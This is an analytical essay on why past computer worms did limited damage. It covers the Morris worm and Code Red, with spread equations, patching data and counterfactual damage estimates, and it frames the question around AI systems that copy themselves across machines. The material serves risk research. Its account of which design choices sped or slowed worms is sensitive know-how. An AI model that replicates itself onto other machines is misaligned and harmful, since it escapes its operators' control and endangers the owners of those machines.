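# What limited the damage of past computer worms, and which limits an AI replicator would remove

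## What a computer worm is and what can limit its damage

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. In 1982, Shoch and Hupp, two researchers at Xerox, took the name from the "tapeworm" program in a John Brunner novel and gave it to harmless programs that moved around a local network doing maintenance. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) traces modern worms to 1988, when a self-copying program broke into several thousand machines through security flaws and disrupted communication across the internet.

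Many more worms followed. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, which plausibly makes these two 2017 worms the costliest cyberattacks ever. But no worm so far has caused a lasting catastrophe.

Past worms may have done limited harm for several reasons, which have different implications for future worms. If the main reason is that their authors had modest aims, the record offers little reassurance about an author who wants to do more. If patches and alert network operators held the worms back, they should also protect against the next worm, at least while defenders stay quick enough. The correct explanation matters more now that AI systems can find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Halstead and Righetti study worms that people build with this help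 and whose code stays fixed after release. Another possibility is an AI replicator, an AI system that copies itself to new machines and runs there, choosing its own steps toward a goal. Perhaps only some of the limits on past worms would apply to such a system.

### How a worm spreads

To spread, a worm has to find another machine, get its code onto that machine and start the code running. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) sorts worms by how they do each of these things. Many worms find machines by scanning, which means trying network addresses at random or in order until they reach a vulnerable machine. The 1988 worm instead used lists of other computers stored on the machines it had infected, because the internet was then so sparse that random guesses would rarely have reached a machine. A few worms wait for other machines to contact them.

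To get into a machine, a worm usually needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the machine's software, and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control. How fast the worm spreads depends heavily on the last step, starting the code. An email worm may sit in an inbox for days until somebody opens the attachment. The fastest worms attack services that are always on, such as web servers, and the worm's code runs as soon as it arrives. The new copy then starts searching for other machines to infect.

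The payload is the part of a worm that does something other than spread. Past payloads have opened back doors for later access, turned machines into spam relays, flooded websites with traffic and erased files. Szor's textbook chapter on worms treats the parts that find targets and spread the infection as essential and the payload as optional. Weaver and colleagues report that having no payload, or one that does not work, is by far the most common case. They explain that broken payloads are common because a worm with a bug in its payload can still spread, while a bug in the spreading code usually stops a worm before many people hear of it. A worm without a working payload can still do harm because its copies load the machines they run on and clog the network.

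The damage from an outbreak is roughly the number of machines the worm reaches times the harm it does to each, plus any disruption caused by its traffic. One of these can be large while another is near zero.

Defenders can fix the flaw a worm exploits or restrict the worm's traffic. A patch is a software update that fixes a flaw, and it protects only the people who install it. The patch window, the time between a patch's release and its installation on most affected machines, can last weeks. Weaver and colleagues attribute the delay partly to neglect and partly to caution, since many organisations collect patches and test them together before installing any. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers start using before a patch exists, so prompt updating does not protect against it.

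Filtering means blocking a worm's traffic in the network, for example by closing the port it uses. (A port is a numbered channel on which a computer offers one kind of service; web servers normally use port 80.) Operators can start filtering before anyone has written a patch and without access to every vulnerable machine. But filtering fast enough is hard. Moore and colleagues concluded from simulations that, to contain a realistic worm, filtering would have to begin automatically, within minutes, and cover nearly all internet paths.

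### The arithmetic of an outbreak

A worm that scans at random grows the way an infectious disease does in a well-mixed population. Let N be the vulnerable population, meaning all the machines that the worm is able to infect, and let i be the fraction of them that it has infected so far. Then

di/dt = K i (1 − i)

K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds per hour at the start of the outbreak. The factor i accounts for all infected machines scanning, and the factor (1 − i) accounts for scans wasted on machines that already have the worm.

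Moore and colleagues show what K consists of. The internet's older addressing scheme, which most worms have scanned, has 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion. A random probe therefore hits a vulnerable machine with probability N/2³², and an infected machine that sends r probes an hour finds

K = r N / 2³²

machines an hour. The solution of the growth equation is an S-shaped curve, i(t) = e^(K(t−T)) / (1 + e^(K(t−T))), where T is the time at which half the vulnerable machines have the worm. Early on the growth is close to exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69/K. Later it flattens, because there is nothing left to infect.

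N does two jobs in this. It sets the ceiling, since the worm cannot infect more machines than are vulnerable, and it also sets the speed, since a scanner finds targets sooner when there are more of them about. An invented example shows how much that second job matters. Suppose a million machines have a certain flaw and a worm that exploits it probes about 8,600 addresses an hour from each infected machine, a little over two a second. Then K is 2 and the worm doubles every 21 minutes. Now suppose that the owners of half the machines had installed the patch before the release. N falls to 500,000, K falls to 1, and the doubling time goes up to 42 minutes. Starting from one infected machine, the two outbreaks run like this:

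| Hours after release | Infected machines, nobody patched | Infected machines, half patched |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,000 | 55 |
| 7 | 546,000 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 998,000 | 21,000 |
| 13 | 1,000,000 | 235,000 |
| 24 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

Patching half the machines cuts the number of infections by a factor of 500 at hour seven, but only by half after a full day. The patches therefore prevent far more than half the damage if operators can start filtering at around hour seven, but only half if nobody does anything for a day. Halving the worm's scanning rate would slow it just as much as the patches do, but it would still eventually reach a million machines.

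The equation treats K as constant, but Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) argue in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* that it falls during a large outbreak, because people patch or disconnect machines and filter traffic, while the worm's own traffic congests the routers. When they included these effects in the model, they estimated that about 60 percent of vulnerable servers were infected at one point in the Code Red outbreak of 2001, whereas the simple equation had implied that nearly all of them were.

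The equation also describes an average worm, and a particular worm can spread faster by chance. If its first few random guesses happen to hit vulnerable machines, later growth multiplies that head start. Moore and colleagues ran 100 simulations of the same worm, similar to Code Red, with only chance differing between runs. After four hours, the worm had infected 55 percent of vulnerable machines on average, but 80 percent at the 95th percentile.

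### Five limiting factors

A limiting factor is anything without which an outbreak would have done more damage. Five of them cover most of what people have proposed as reasons for the mild record:

- Aims, or what the author wanted the worm to do. An author who plans to use infected machines as spam relays needs those machines to keep working.
- Errors in the worm's code. The first version of Code Red had a fault in its random number generator and spread poorly.
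- Luck, meaning events that neither the author nor the defenders planned. WannaCry had a kill switch, a condition in its code that made it stop, and a researcher came across it by accident.
- Defense, which takes in patching, filtering and the coordination of both. During Code Red, operators blocked incoming traffic on port 80 to protect their own networks.
- The size of the vulnerable population. A worm that attacks a rarely used program soon runs out of machines.

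These factors overlap. A patch installed before the worm appears shrinks the vulnerable population, but it counts as defense because it is the defenders' work. The population factor therefore covers how many machines within the worm's reach ran the flawed software before any patching. A kill switch is harder to classify because the author's mistake, the researcher's alertness and chance may all contribute to it.

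A worm's aims and errors are also linked because both depend on who writes it. Weaver and colleagues list motives ranging from curiosity and pride to extortion and warfare, and say that a destructive, well-tuned worm takes patience and care that attackers don't often have. If they are right, worms with mild aims would also tend to have sloppy code.

Errors and luck can also make an outbreak worse. According to Weaver and colleagues, the speed of Slammer, a 2003 worm, was a side effect of its compact design that its author apparently had not intended. An email worm called SirCam attached random files from infected computers to the messages it sent, which leaked people's documents even though no one had set out to steal them. The 1988 worm was an experiment that escaped. A lucky start, like those in the simulations, also helps a worm spread.

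### The test for each outbreak

We can find out how much a factor mattered by asking how much more damage would have followed if that factor had been different and everything else had stayed the same. We call this extra damage the counterfactual damage.

Insurers use the same method and call it downward counterfactual analysis. *Reimagining history* (Lloyd's, 2017) gives the example of an Air Canada flight that came within 30 metres of the ground in July 2017 while heading for a taxiway at San Francisco airport where four full planes were waiting. A table of past losses would record no loss for that flight, though a few more seconds might have made it the worst accident in aviation history. Gallagher Re's *A History of Near Misses* recommends the method for cyber insurance in particular, because its list of past losses is so short.

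In *Reimagining the WannaCry Cyberattack* (2017), RMS, a company that models catastrophe risks for insurers, changed a single factor. It suggested that WannaCry might have infected ten times as many Windows 7 computers if Microsoft had not already issued a patch. Worst-case estimates, such as Halstead and Righetti's figure of around $100 billion for the worst plausible versions of WannaCry and NotPetya, help to bound the danger. But a worst case can combine several changes, and then the estimate doesn't show which of them mattered.

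Changing one factor requires specifying how it changes. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that the number of deaths prevented by eliminating obesity depends on how it is eliminated, and diet and surgery would give different answers. Similarly, "suppose the author had been more malicious" is too vague to have an answer, because a worm that wipes a machine at once may destroy its own means of spreading, while one that waits a week may not. For aims, the change is usually a destructive payload on the same worm; for errors, code that works as its author intended; for luck, an ordinary run of events in place of the fortunate one; for defense, the absence of a named patch, filter or joint effort; and for the vulnerable population, a flaw in software that many more machines run.

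People would probably respond faster to a worm that destroyed files than to one that only slowed their computers, so damage estimates that change only the worm's aim and hold everything else fixed are likely to be too high.

Estimates of worm damage depend on which losses they include. In 2004, Weaver and Paxson estimated that a worst-case worm attack would cost $50 billion. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004), they counted lost productivity, repair time, lost data and damaged systems, but left out knock-on losses and any effect on critical infrastructure. A third researcher, Stuart Staniford, took his name off the paper because he thought the figure was too low. Halstead and Righetti reviewed published damage figures for past worms and judged many of them unreliable. Figures this uncertain can support about four coarse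 verdicts, but not finer distinctions.

A factor is "decisive" if removing only that factor would probably have made the damage several times larger, and "partial" if removing it would have increased the damage by less than that. It is "absent" if it did not noticeably limit the damage, and "made it worse" if the outbreak would have been milder without it.

More than one factor can be decisive in the same outbreak, because the verdicts are not shares of a fixed total. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe disease as the product of component causes that are sufficient only in combination. Removing any one of them prevents the case, so the whole case can be attributed to each. Levine explains that this is why the shares researchers assign to causes one at a time usually add up to more than 100 percent. In *Disease Attribution to Multiple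 Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, the shares of esophageal cancer deaths attributed to smoking, alcohol, high body mass, a diet low in fruit and chewing tobacco add up to 115.8 percent.

A worm can infect a machine only if the machine is unpatched and the worm has an open path to it. Either a patch or a filter would have prevented such an infection, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them. Adding up the separate effects of the limits can also give too low a total. If a machine is both patched and behind a filter, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the test would count both as absent even though together they prevented the infection. When two limits overlap like this, the test has to consider what would have happened without both.

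## The Morris worm, 1988: a harmless aim and a costly error

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet. The network then linked about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, government laboratories and research companies. By the next morning many of these machines were too slow to use. The worm erased no files and stole no data. Morris had written a rule to limit the number of copies on each machine, and its failure caused most of the harm.

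### How it spread

The worm ran only on Sun-3 workstations and VAX computers that used versions of the Unix operating system derived from work at the University of California, Berkeley. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in the criminal case against Morris, lists four ways the worm got into computers. It exploited flaws in two common programs, one that handled mail and another, called finger, that looked up information about other users. It also used a feature that let trusted machines log in to each other without a password, and it guessed passwords. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that at some sites the worm quickly guessed more than half of the passwords correctly.

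According to Spafford's chronology, the worm was running at Cornell at about 5 pm Eastern time and at Stanford by 9 pm. Before 1 am it had also reached Berkeley, Princeton, Maryland and Utah. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* describes the attack on the main computer science machine at the University of Utah, giving all times in Pacific time. The machine's load average, the number of programs waiting for the processor, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of night. The worm arrived at 8:49 pm, and the load reached 5 at 9:21 and 16 at 10:01. At 10:06 the machine hit its limit of 100 active processes and nobody could use it. An administrator killed the copies at 10:20, but by 10:41 new infections had pushed the load to 27.

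### Why the copies piled up

According to the court, Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and give the worm away, so each new copy was supposed to check for an older one. But administrators could have exploited this check by setting up a decoy that always reported an existing copy. Morris therefore made an exception for one copy in seven. The analyses of the code show how the rule worked:

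1. A new copy first tried to infect at least one other machine.
2. With a probability of one in seven, it then skipped the check and kept running indefinitely.
3. Otherwise it looked for an older copy on the same machine. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers, in effect tossing a coin, and the loser set a flag to quit.
4. The loser did not quit at once. It first collected the names of machines and users to attack and tried a batch of likely passwords on every account.

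(The court describes the exception slightly differently, as copying on every seventh "yes", which has much the same effect.)

Letting one in seven new copies stay on an infected machine would have added few copies if the worm had seldom reached the same machine twice. Morris expected restarts, typically every week or two, to clear the surplus copies. If seven new copies had arrived in a week, one on average would have stayed. In fact they arrived far faster. Spafford mentions a machine at the University of Chicago that logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell in seven and a half hours. Had they all succeeded, the one-in-seven exception alone would have left about 32 extra copies running by the end of that period, and about 100 after a full day at the same rate.

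Attempts were this frequent because infected machines kept attacking each other. Seeley explains that a new copy started without its parent's list of infected machines, so it soon tried to infect the parent's machine again. In a department with 50 infected machines, each could be attacked by the other 49.

The check also failed more often as the load rose. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, found that when several copies started within a few seconds of each other, most could miss the check and never take part in another. On a slow machine, the exchange of numbers could time out, and the new copy would carry on as if it were alone. Extra copies slowed the machine, which let even more copies keep running.

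Spafford thinks the one-in-seven exception was probably the main cause of the overload. Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the timing faults and on the delay before a losing copy quit. Morris chose the exception deliberately but based it on a bad estimate, while the timing faults were ordinary bugs. Both count as errors here because Morris apparently did not intend either result.

The surplus copies also made the worm spread faster. Each copy shuffled its list of targets differently, so a machine with ten copies could attack others perhaps ten times as fast as a machine with one. This is the same as a higher probing rate in the growth equation.

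### What Morris intended

The court states that Morris's goal was to show how inadequate computer network security was. This is limited evidence of his intent, because the jury could convict him without deciding whether he had meant to overload anything. The main question on appeal was whether prosecutors had to prove that Morris meant to cause a loss, and the court held that they only had to prove intentional access without authorization. The trial judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

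Much of the worm's design makes little sense if Morris meant to clog the network. The worm disguised its name, regularly replaced its running process with a fresh one and spent much of its time asleep, all of which helped to hide it. Morris also contacted a friend on the night of the release about how to stop it, and the two eventually sent out a warning with instructions. Spafford (1989), in *The Internet Worm*, written before the trial, warned against reading a motive into the code, but thought it possible that Morris had meant to clog the network. The worm had no mechanism to stop its spread, and starting it took a complicated command, so an accidental release was unlikely.

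The evidence on the payload is much firmer. Spafford, Seeley, and Eichin and Rochlis all examined the decompiled program and found no code meant to do damage. The worm deleted only files it had created, left behind no code set to run later, and did not send the passwords it guessed to anyone. Spafford notes that someone with Morris's skill could easily have added destructive commands.

Others at the time also thought that a destructive version would have taken little work. Computer experts consulted for the US General Accounting Office's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) said that a slightly enhanced worm could have erased files, or altered them for weeks without being noticed. The team at MIT kept its reconstructed source code private because it feared that somebody would add a destructive line or two and release the worm again. One technical limit was that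 the worm almost never gained administrator privileges, so it could probably have destroyed only the files that the accounts it had broken into were allowed to change. On a research machine, those could still include years of somebody's work, if there was no backup.

### Errors that slowed it

Eichin and Rochlis call the small program that fetched the rest of the worm robust and fairly portable, but they list many faults and missed opportunities elsewhere in the code. The attack through finger worked only on VAX machines, although the Suns had the same flaw, and Spafford estimates that a Sun version would have taken hours to write. A test meant to skip unsuitable targets also skipped some vulnerable mail servers. The routines for guessing addresses at random seem not to have worked.

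Some faults made the worm easier to find or stop. Its test connections left error messages in system logs, which later helped to date the first attacks. It also had to compile part of itself on every new machine, turning source code into a program the machine could run. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, points out that this requirement kept the worm off some well-guarded machines that had no compiler and gave defenders a simple countermeasure.

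### How many machines

The worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet. Eichin and Rochlis, who were at MIT, trace that figure to "a pure guess" about MIT's own machines. On the Thursday night, two MIT officials told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. Reporters then applied the 10 percent to the whole network, and some reported "at least" 6,000.

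No one was responsible for counting infected machines, and GAO found no official estimate. GAO also objected that other sites did not have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the internet arrived at 1,000 to 3,000. *Is Your System Safe?* (Hayes, 1990) gives a maximum of 3,000 disabled machines. Spafford first put the share at under 5 percent, or fewer than 3,000 machines, but Spafford's later paper *A Failure to Learn from the Past* cites estimates of 3,000 to 6,000. An administrator at Stanford wrote at the time that the worm had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on campus. If that was right, Stanford alone had more than 1,200 infected machines, which supports the higher estimates. The evidence supports only a rough range of 1,000 to 6,000.

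The cost is just as uncertain. The Harvard researcher estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that range must be too low, because NASA Ames put its losses at $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore at $100,000, a total of $172,500. GAO attributes these losses mainly to staff time. Even the top of the range is about a hundredth of the estimate for WannaCry.

### The response

Nobody was responsible for security across the internet, so the response came from people who already knew each other, mostly at universities. Groups at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue captured copies of the worm and began to translate its machine code back into code a programmer could read.

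Keith Bostic at Berkeley posted the first fix just before 6 am on Thursday, about 13 hours after the release. It closed the flaw in the mail program and advised administrators to rename their compilers. Renaming the compiler stopped the worm however it got in, but the mail patch alone did not, and that afternoon staff at Purdue found the worm back on machines they had patched. According to Spafford, people at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the patch was not enough, but had not publicised it. Berkeley posted patches for both program flaws on Thursday evening, but they arrived corrupted, and many sites did not get them until Friday. Most sites were rid of the worm by Friday night.

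Meanwhile, many sites had cut themselves off. The Defense Communications Agency shut the mail links between the military network and the research network for almost a day. Eichin and Rochlis judged that full disconnection kept the worm out very effectively. Turning off only mail did not work, since the worm had other ways in. Both measures also blocked news of how to fight the worm. At MIT's Media Lab, Pascal Chesnais posted a notice at 3:10 am saying outside mail would stay off until somebody worked out how to kill the worm and how to tell everyone without using email.

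A warning from Morris's friend, Andy Sudduth of Harvard, shows the harm this did. Sudduth posted it anonymously at 3:34 am on Thursday, with three steps for stopping the worm. One was to fix or turn off finger, and Berkeley didn't post a patch for the finger flaw until more than 15 hours later. The message reached MIT at 5:59 on Saturday morning, about 50 hours after Sudduth sent it, according to the routing record that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce. Seeley traces the delay to a mail relay that its operators had shut down to combat the worm, though the court blamed a clogged network. MIT and Berkeley could work together because they never cut their outside connections.

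Soon afterwards, the Defense Department's research agency paid for a permanent Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

### Which factors limited the damage

Errors in the worm made this outbreak worse, unlike the errors that held back some later worms, such as Code Red. If the limit on copies had worked, infected machines would have run almost normally. Administrators who eventually found the worm would still have had to remove it, close the flaws and check for tampering. If the other faults had been corrected too, the worm would have reached more machines but done very little harm to each.

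The overload also exposed the worm within hours. Early discovery prevented little damage because the worm had no payload. If it had been designed to alter files quietly over several weeks, the same error would have reduced the damage.

The damage was limited mainly because the worm was not designed to destroy anything. Sites lost staff time and computing time, and their machines worked again once administrators had removed the worm. If it had erased files, sites would have had to restore what they had backed up and would have lost the rest. Even with the worm's limited privileges, that would probably have multiplied the losses several times.

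The number of vulnerable machines was probably decisive too, though nobody counted them. Eichin and Rochlis say that most computers on the internet were never in danger. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts in 12 hours but no infections, because none of the targeted machines was susceptible. A Berkeley researcher told GAO that about three-quarters of internet computers ran some version of Unix. A flaw common to all versions would have exposed some 45,000 machines, over seven times the highest estimate of the number infected.

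The patches and shared analysis shortened the outbreak, but they came after the worm had infected many machines, and disconnecting sites from the network delayed some of the help. Several groups found the same fixes independently, so losing any one group would have made little difference. If no group had found them, the outbreak would have lasted longer, but a site could still have disconnected, cleaned its machines and worked without the network, which many sites could tolerate for a while in 1988. The Media Lab chose to disconnect because its users minded losing the network less than losing their computers.

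No lucky accident limited the worm's damage, and the timing was awkward because about 40 leading Unix administrators and supporters were due at a workshop in Berkeley that Thursday morning. Some were already there when their machines back home began to fail.

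## Code Red, 2001: two versions that differed by one error

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread among computers running Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server software. Its first version contained an error that, unlike Morris's, slowed the worm down. A week later somebody released a second version without the error. Both versions exploited the same flaw and shared nearly all their code, so comparing them comes close to a controlled experiment on the effect of one error.

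The security company eEye announced the flaw on 18 June. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June, 16 days before the first version of the worm appeared on 12 July, according to *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002). Most of the figures on the outbreak come from these three researchers, who worked at CAIDA, a group in San Diego that measures internet traffic.

### Why version 1 spread slowly

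Programs usually get random numbers from a formula that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. Each copy of Code Red ran about a hundred scanning routines at once, and in version 1 each routine had a fixed seed. Every infected machine therefore worked through the same lists of addresses in the same order, starting from the top.

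Each new copy tried addresses that older copies had already tried. Only the copy furthest along each list reached new addresses, so the number of infections grew roughly linearly instead of doubling repeatedly.

Moore and colleagues were monitoring a nearly empty block of about 17 million addresses, 1/256 of the internet's address space. Machines infected with version 1 always probed the same 23 addresses in the block. When the researchers rebuilt the worm's lists from its code, they found the same 23 addresses. The first three machines to probe the block were not on any of the lists, so the worm's author had probably infected them directly. Two seemed to be in the United States and one in Foshan, China.

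### What the correction did

On 17 July, *Initial analysis of the .ida "Code Red" Worm* (Maiffret, 2001) reported attacks from more than 5,000 addresses over three days. *"Code Red" Worm Exploiting Buffer Overflow In IIS Indexing Service DLL* (2001), a warning from CERT/CC, the response team founded after the Morris worm, reported more than 13,000 affected machines by 19 July.

Version 2 appeared the same day at about 10:00 UTC. It used a different seed on each machine, and by midnight it had infected 359,104 machines. That was about 28 times as many as version 1 had infected, in a twelfth of the time. Version 2 averaged roughly 26,000 new machines an hour, compared with about 80 for version 1. If CERT/CC's figure includes some early infections by version 2, the real gap was wider.

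The two versions differed in slightly more than the seed. Ryan Permeh and Marc Maiffret of eEye found that about 13 bytes had changed (Maiffret 2001, *CodeRed: the next generation*). Some of these changes stopped the worm from replacing a server's web pages with the message "Hacked by Chinese", as version 1 had done. Moore and colleagues describe the seed as the only difference, but CERT/CC also noted that the later version left web pages alone. Without the message, administrators had one less sign of infection, so they may have cleaned their machines more slowly. But slower cleaning could hardly produce a 28-fold difference within 14 hours. Version 2 also faced slightly harder conditions, because owners had another week to install the patch and eEye had published a warning. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from the seed.

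Permeh and Maiffret assumed that the worm's author had disabled the randomness on purpose, because version 1 already contained code that calculated a changing seed from the clock and then discarded it. They mention a theory that version 1 was a survey, meant to give version 2 many machines to start from. The shared lists would have made such a survey easy, because anyone watching an address near the top of a list would have seen a probe from every infected machine, which is how eEye tracked the worm.

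The growth of version 2 doesn't suggest a large head start, though. Stuart Staniford, who was also tracking the worm, estimated that each infected machine at first found 1.8 others an hour, a doubling time of about 23 minutes. New infections peaked at about 16:30, which fits a start from a handful of machines. If version 2 had started from 10,000 machines at 10:00, the peak would have come at around noon. Zou and colleagues call the fixed seed a coding error, and that remains the likelier explanation.

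The error protected the internet for only a week, because correcting it took a tiny change to existing code. During that week, eEye analyzed version 1 and published its findings. Version 2 kept the same timetable and target, so defenders knew both before the large outbreak began.

### The limits the author built in

Code Red spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month. On the 20th, by the infected machine's clock, it stopped spreading and began to flood a White House web server with traffic. About a week later it went dormant. It was stored only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it, but it could reinfect an unpatched machine within minutes. On 19 July the worm infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

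The flood targeted a fixed numerical address. If the author had used the site's name instead, the worm could have followed the site to a new address. GCN's *White House sidesteps Code Red worm* (2001) reports that the White House moved its site to the next address, from one ending in 91 to one ending in 92. The site's internet provider also blocked traffic to the old address, according to a message by Ryan Russell of SecurityFocus quoted in Maiffret's reply on the Bugtraq mailing list (2001). The worm also checked that a web server was answering at the address before it attacked. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) calls the attack "trivially easy" to disable.

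Copies that stopped on the 20th should have stayed dormant. GAO's chief technologist told Congress that tests by CERT/CC, the FBI's infrastructure protection centre and a private company had found no way for a dormant copy to start again (Rhodes 2001, *Information Security*). But some infected machines had the wrong date, so their copies kept scanning after the others had stopped. An FBI official quoted in GCN's *G-men hunt for Code Red's source* (2001) said these were a tiny percentage of infected machines. As CERT/CC (2001) had predicted in a second advisory, they were enough to restart the outbreak on 1 August, when the worm was scheduled to spread again.

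### Patching before and after 1 August

The halt gave owners 12 days to patch. On 29 July, several organisations jointly published CERT/CC's *Public Alert about the Code Red worm* (2001), which set 31 July as the deadline.

Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 addresses a day from 24 July to 28 August to find out how many owners had patched their machines. They drew the addresses at random from the 359,000 infected on 19 July. Up to 31 July, the number of patched machines grew by an average of 1.5 percent a day. After the worm returned on 1 August, the patched share rose from 32 to 64 percent. The worm's return evidently prompted more owners to patch than the earlier warnings had.

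Patching rates differed widely between countries. By 14 August, owners had patched 66 percent of the machines in the United Kingdom and 60 percent in the United States, but only 20 percent in Korea and 13 percent in China. Moore and colleagues blame poor communication with non-English-speaking countries. This can't be the whole explanation, since the rate was 56 percent in Germany but only 37 percent in Australia. University machines had the highest rate, at 81 percent.

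Many owners probably didn't know they had anything to patch. In August the number of infected machines rose at about 8 am local time and fell in the afternoon and evening. Companies don't switch off their web servers at night, so Moore and colleagues suspect that many of these machines were office desktops running IIS without the user's knowledge.

Commercial websites reacted much faster. Netcraft (2001), a company that surveys web servers, tested IIS sites that handled encrypted transactions, such as online shops. It found 35 percent of newly tested sites vulnerable to Code Red in July and 2 percent in August. The samples were small, at most a few hundred sites a month, but the rate was still only 2.5 percent in October (Prettejohn, 2001, *October 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey*). Some owners did more than patch. Smith (2001), in *Netcraft Web Server Survey September*, reports that IIS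 had disappeared from 80,000 addresses, and that only about 2,000 of them had switched to a rival web server. Most of the others had apparently gone offline or behind a filter.

Both the CAIDA and the Netcraft figures have gaps. CAIDA could check only machines that answered, and internet providers often reassign addresses, so a test did not always reach the machine that had been infected. CAIDA's sample also included only machines whose owners had failed to patch in time for the first outbreak, so it probably understates how quickly internet users as a whole patched.

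### The two-factor model

The basic growth equation describes the early hours of 19 July well, but not the evening. Two networks recorded fewer and fewer of the worm's probes between 20:00 and midnight UTC, before the programmed halt. In the equation, the number of infected machines can level off but never fall.

Zou and colleagues therefore added human countermeasures and congestion. Written as shares of the vulnerable population, their model is

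di/dt = K s i − γ i

dr/dt = γ i

dq/dt = μ s (i + r)

K = K₀ (1 − i)^η

Here i is the share of machines spreading the worm, r is the share that had the worm until somebody cleaned, patched or disconnected them, and q is the share that owners protected before the worm arrived. The remaining share, s = 1 − i − r − q, can still be infected.

People stop infected machines from spreading the worm at the rate γ. They protect uninfected machines at a rate that depends on μ and on how many machines have already had the worm, because more people hear about an outbreak as it grows. The exponent η describes congestion, which slows each machine's search for targets as more machines scan. Zou and colleagues set η to 3, so when 30 percent of the machines are spreading the worm, K has dropped to about a third of its starting value. If γ, μ and η are all zero, the model reduces to the basic equation.

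In this model, the number of machines spreading the worm starts to fall once K s drops below γ, when people remove infected machines faster than the worm infects new ones. The model's curve closely matches the observed counts from noon to midnight, including the evening decline.

But Zou and colleagues chose the parameters to match those same counts, and they assumed a vulnerable population of one million. The close fit therefore shows only that countermeasures and congestion could have caused the decline. Their estimate that the worm had reached about 60 percent of vulnerable servers by 19:00 UTC depends on the same choices.

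The decline may also have come from people switching off their office desktops at the end of the day. It ran from 20:00 to midnight UTC, which was 4 to 8 pm on the US east coast, and 44 percent of the infected machines were in the United States. A computer that is switched off stops probing, just as a cleaned one does, so the model may have counted these shutdowns as countermeasures.

The evidence for congestion is mixed. Some small routers ran out of memory and restarted under the load of probes to unusual addresses. Some home routers, printers and other devices that the worm could not infect also crashed when it contacted them. Roughan, Li and colleagues (2006) examined whether the bursts of routing updates during Code Red and two later worms had slowed traffic across the internet. They found degraded performance during Slammer in 2003, but not during Code Red.

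### What ended the July outbreak

Patching came too late to explain much of the slowdown on 19 July. The patched share was 32 percent at the start of August and had been rising by 1.5 percent a day, which implies that it was between 21 and 29 percent on 24 July, depending on whether the daily increase refers to all machines or only to those already patched. It was presumably lower on 19 July, five days earlier. Zou and colleagues point out that more than 150,000 infected machines had stopped probing before midnight. But Moore and Shannon say that most machines stopped in the last hour of the day, and they attribute this to the programmed halt.

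A shortage of new machines to infect probably did more to slow the worm. New infections peaked at more than 2,000 a minute in the late afternoon and then tapered off, as happens when most vulnerable machines are already infected. CERT/CC estimated that version 2 could infect every vulnerable server in less than 18 hours, and it had 14 hours to spread.

The August outbreak suggests that the worm had missed some vulnerable machines in July. If owners had patched 32 percent of the machines infected in July, about 244,000 of them remained vulnerable. On 1 August the worm infected about 275,000 machines, so at least 31,000 of these had probably not been infected in July. Some may have been new, or switched off on 19 July.

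The programmed halt ended the outbreak, but it prevented fewer infections than had already happened. If Zou and colleagues are right about the 60 percent, at most about 600,000 machines were vulnerable, and the halt spared at most 240,000 of them. If the worm was closer to saturation, the halt spared fewer. The halt also stopped the probing traffic for 12 days, which gave operators some relief, but most owners of infected machines did not use the time to patch.

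### How much each factor mattered

The fixed seed decisively limited version 1. Errors only partly limited version 2, whose author had still aimed the flood at an address that the White House could abandon. According to Zou and colleagues, the exploit also failed on Windows NT, an older system that ran IIS, though CERT/CC listed NT servers among those at risk.

The author's aims were the main limit on the damage from version 2. The exploit gave the worm complete control of a machine, which the Morris worm had almost never obtained. Moore and Shannon say that it could easily have corrupted data or reformatted hard drives. Destroying data immediately would have slowed the spread, but the worm already waited until the 20th to start its attack. If it had been programmed to erase files on that date, it would have done so on several hundred thousand machines. Owners, who in fact only had to restart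 and patch their computers, would have had to rebuild them and would have lost whatever they had not backed up.

It is hard to say what this would have cost because estimates of the actual cost are weak. Rhodes cites an estimate of more than $2.4 billion from the consulting firm Computer Economics, which also counted 975,000 infected servers. That is about $2,500 per infected server, which is high for a restart and a patch, but the total also includes lost productivity and the inspection of servers that never had the worm.

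A separate worm, CodeRedII, showed how little prevented a more harmful payload. It appeared on 4 August, exploited the same flaw and installed a back door through which anyone could take over the machine. Neither restarting nor patching the machine removed the back door, and the US government advised reformatting the disk and reinstalling everything. In October Prettejohn still found back doors on about 11 percent of newly tested commerce sites, though an earlier worm had left some of them.

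The number of vulnerable machines was probably decisive as well. Microsoft's web server software ran about a quarter of the world's websites in July 2001, and Apache ran 59 percent, so a similar flaw in Apache would have exposed roughly twice as many sites. A flaw in a part of Windows that ran on every desktop would have exposed far more machines than either, since most personal computers did not run a web server.

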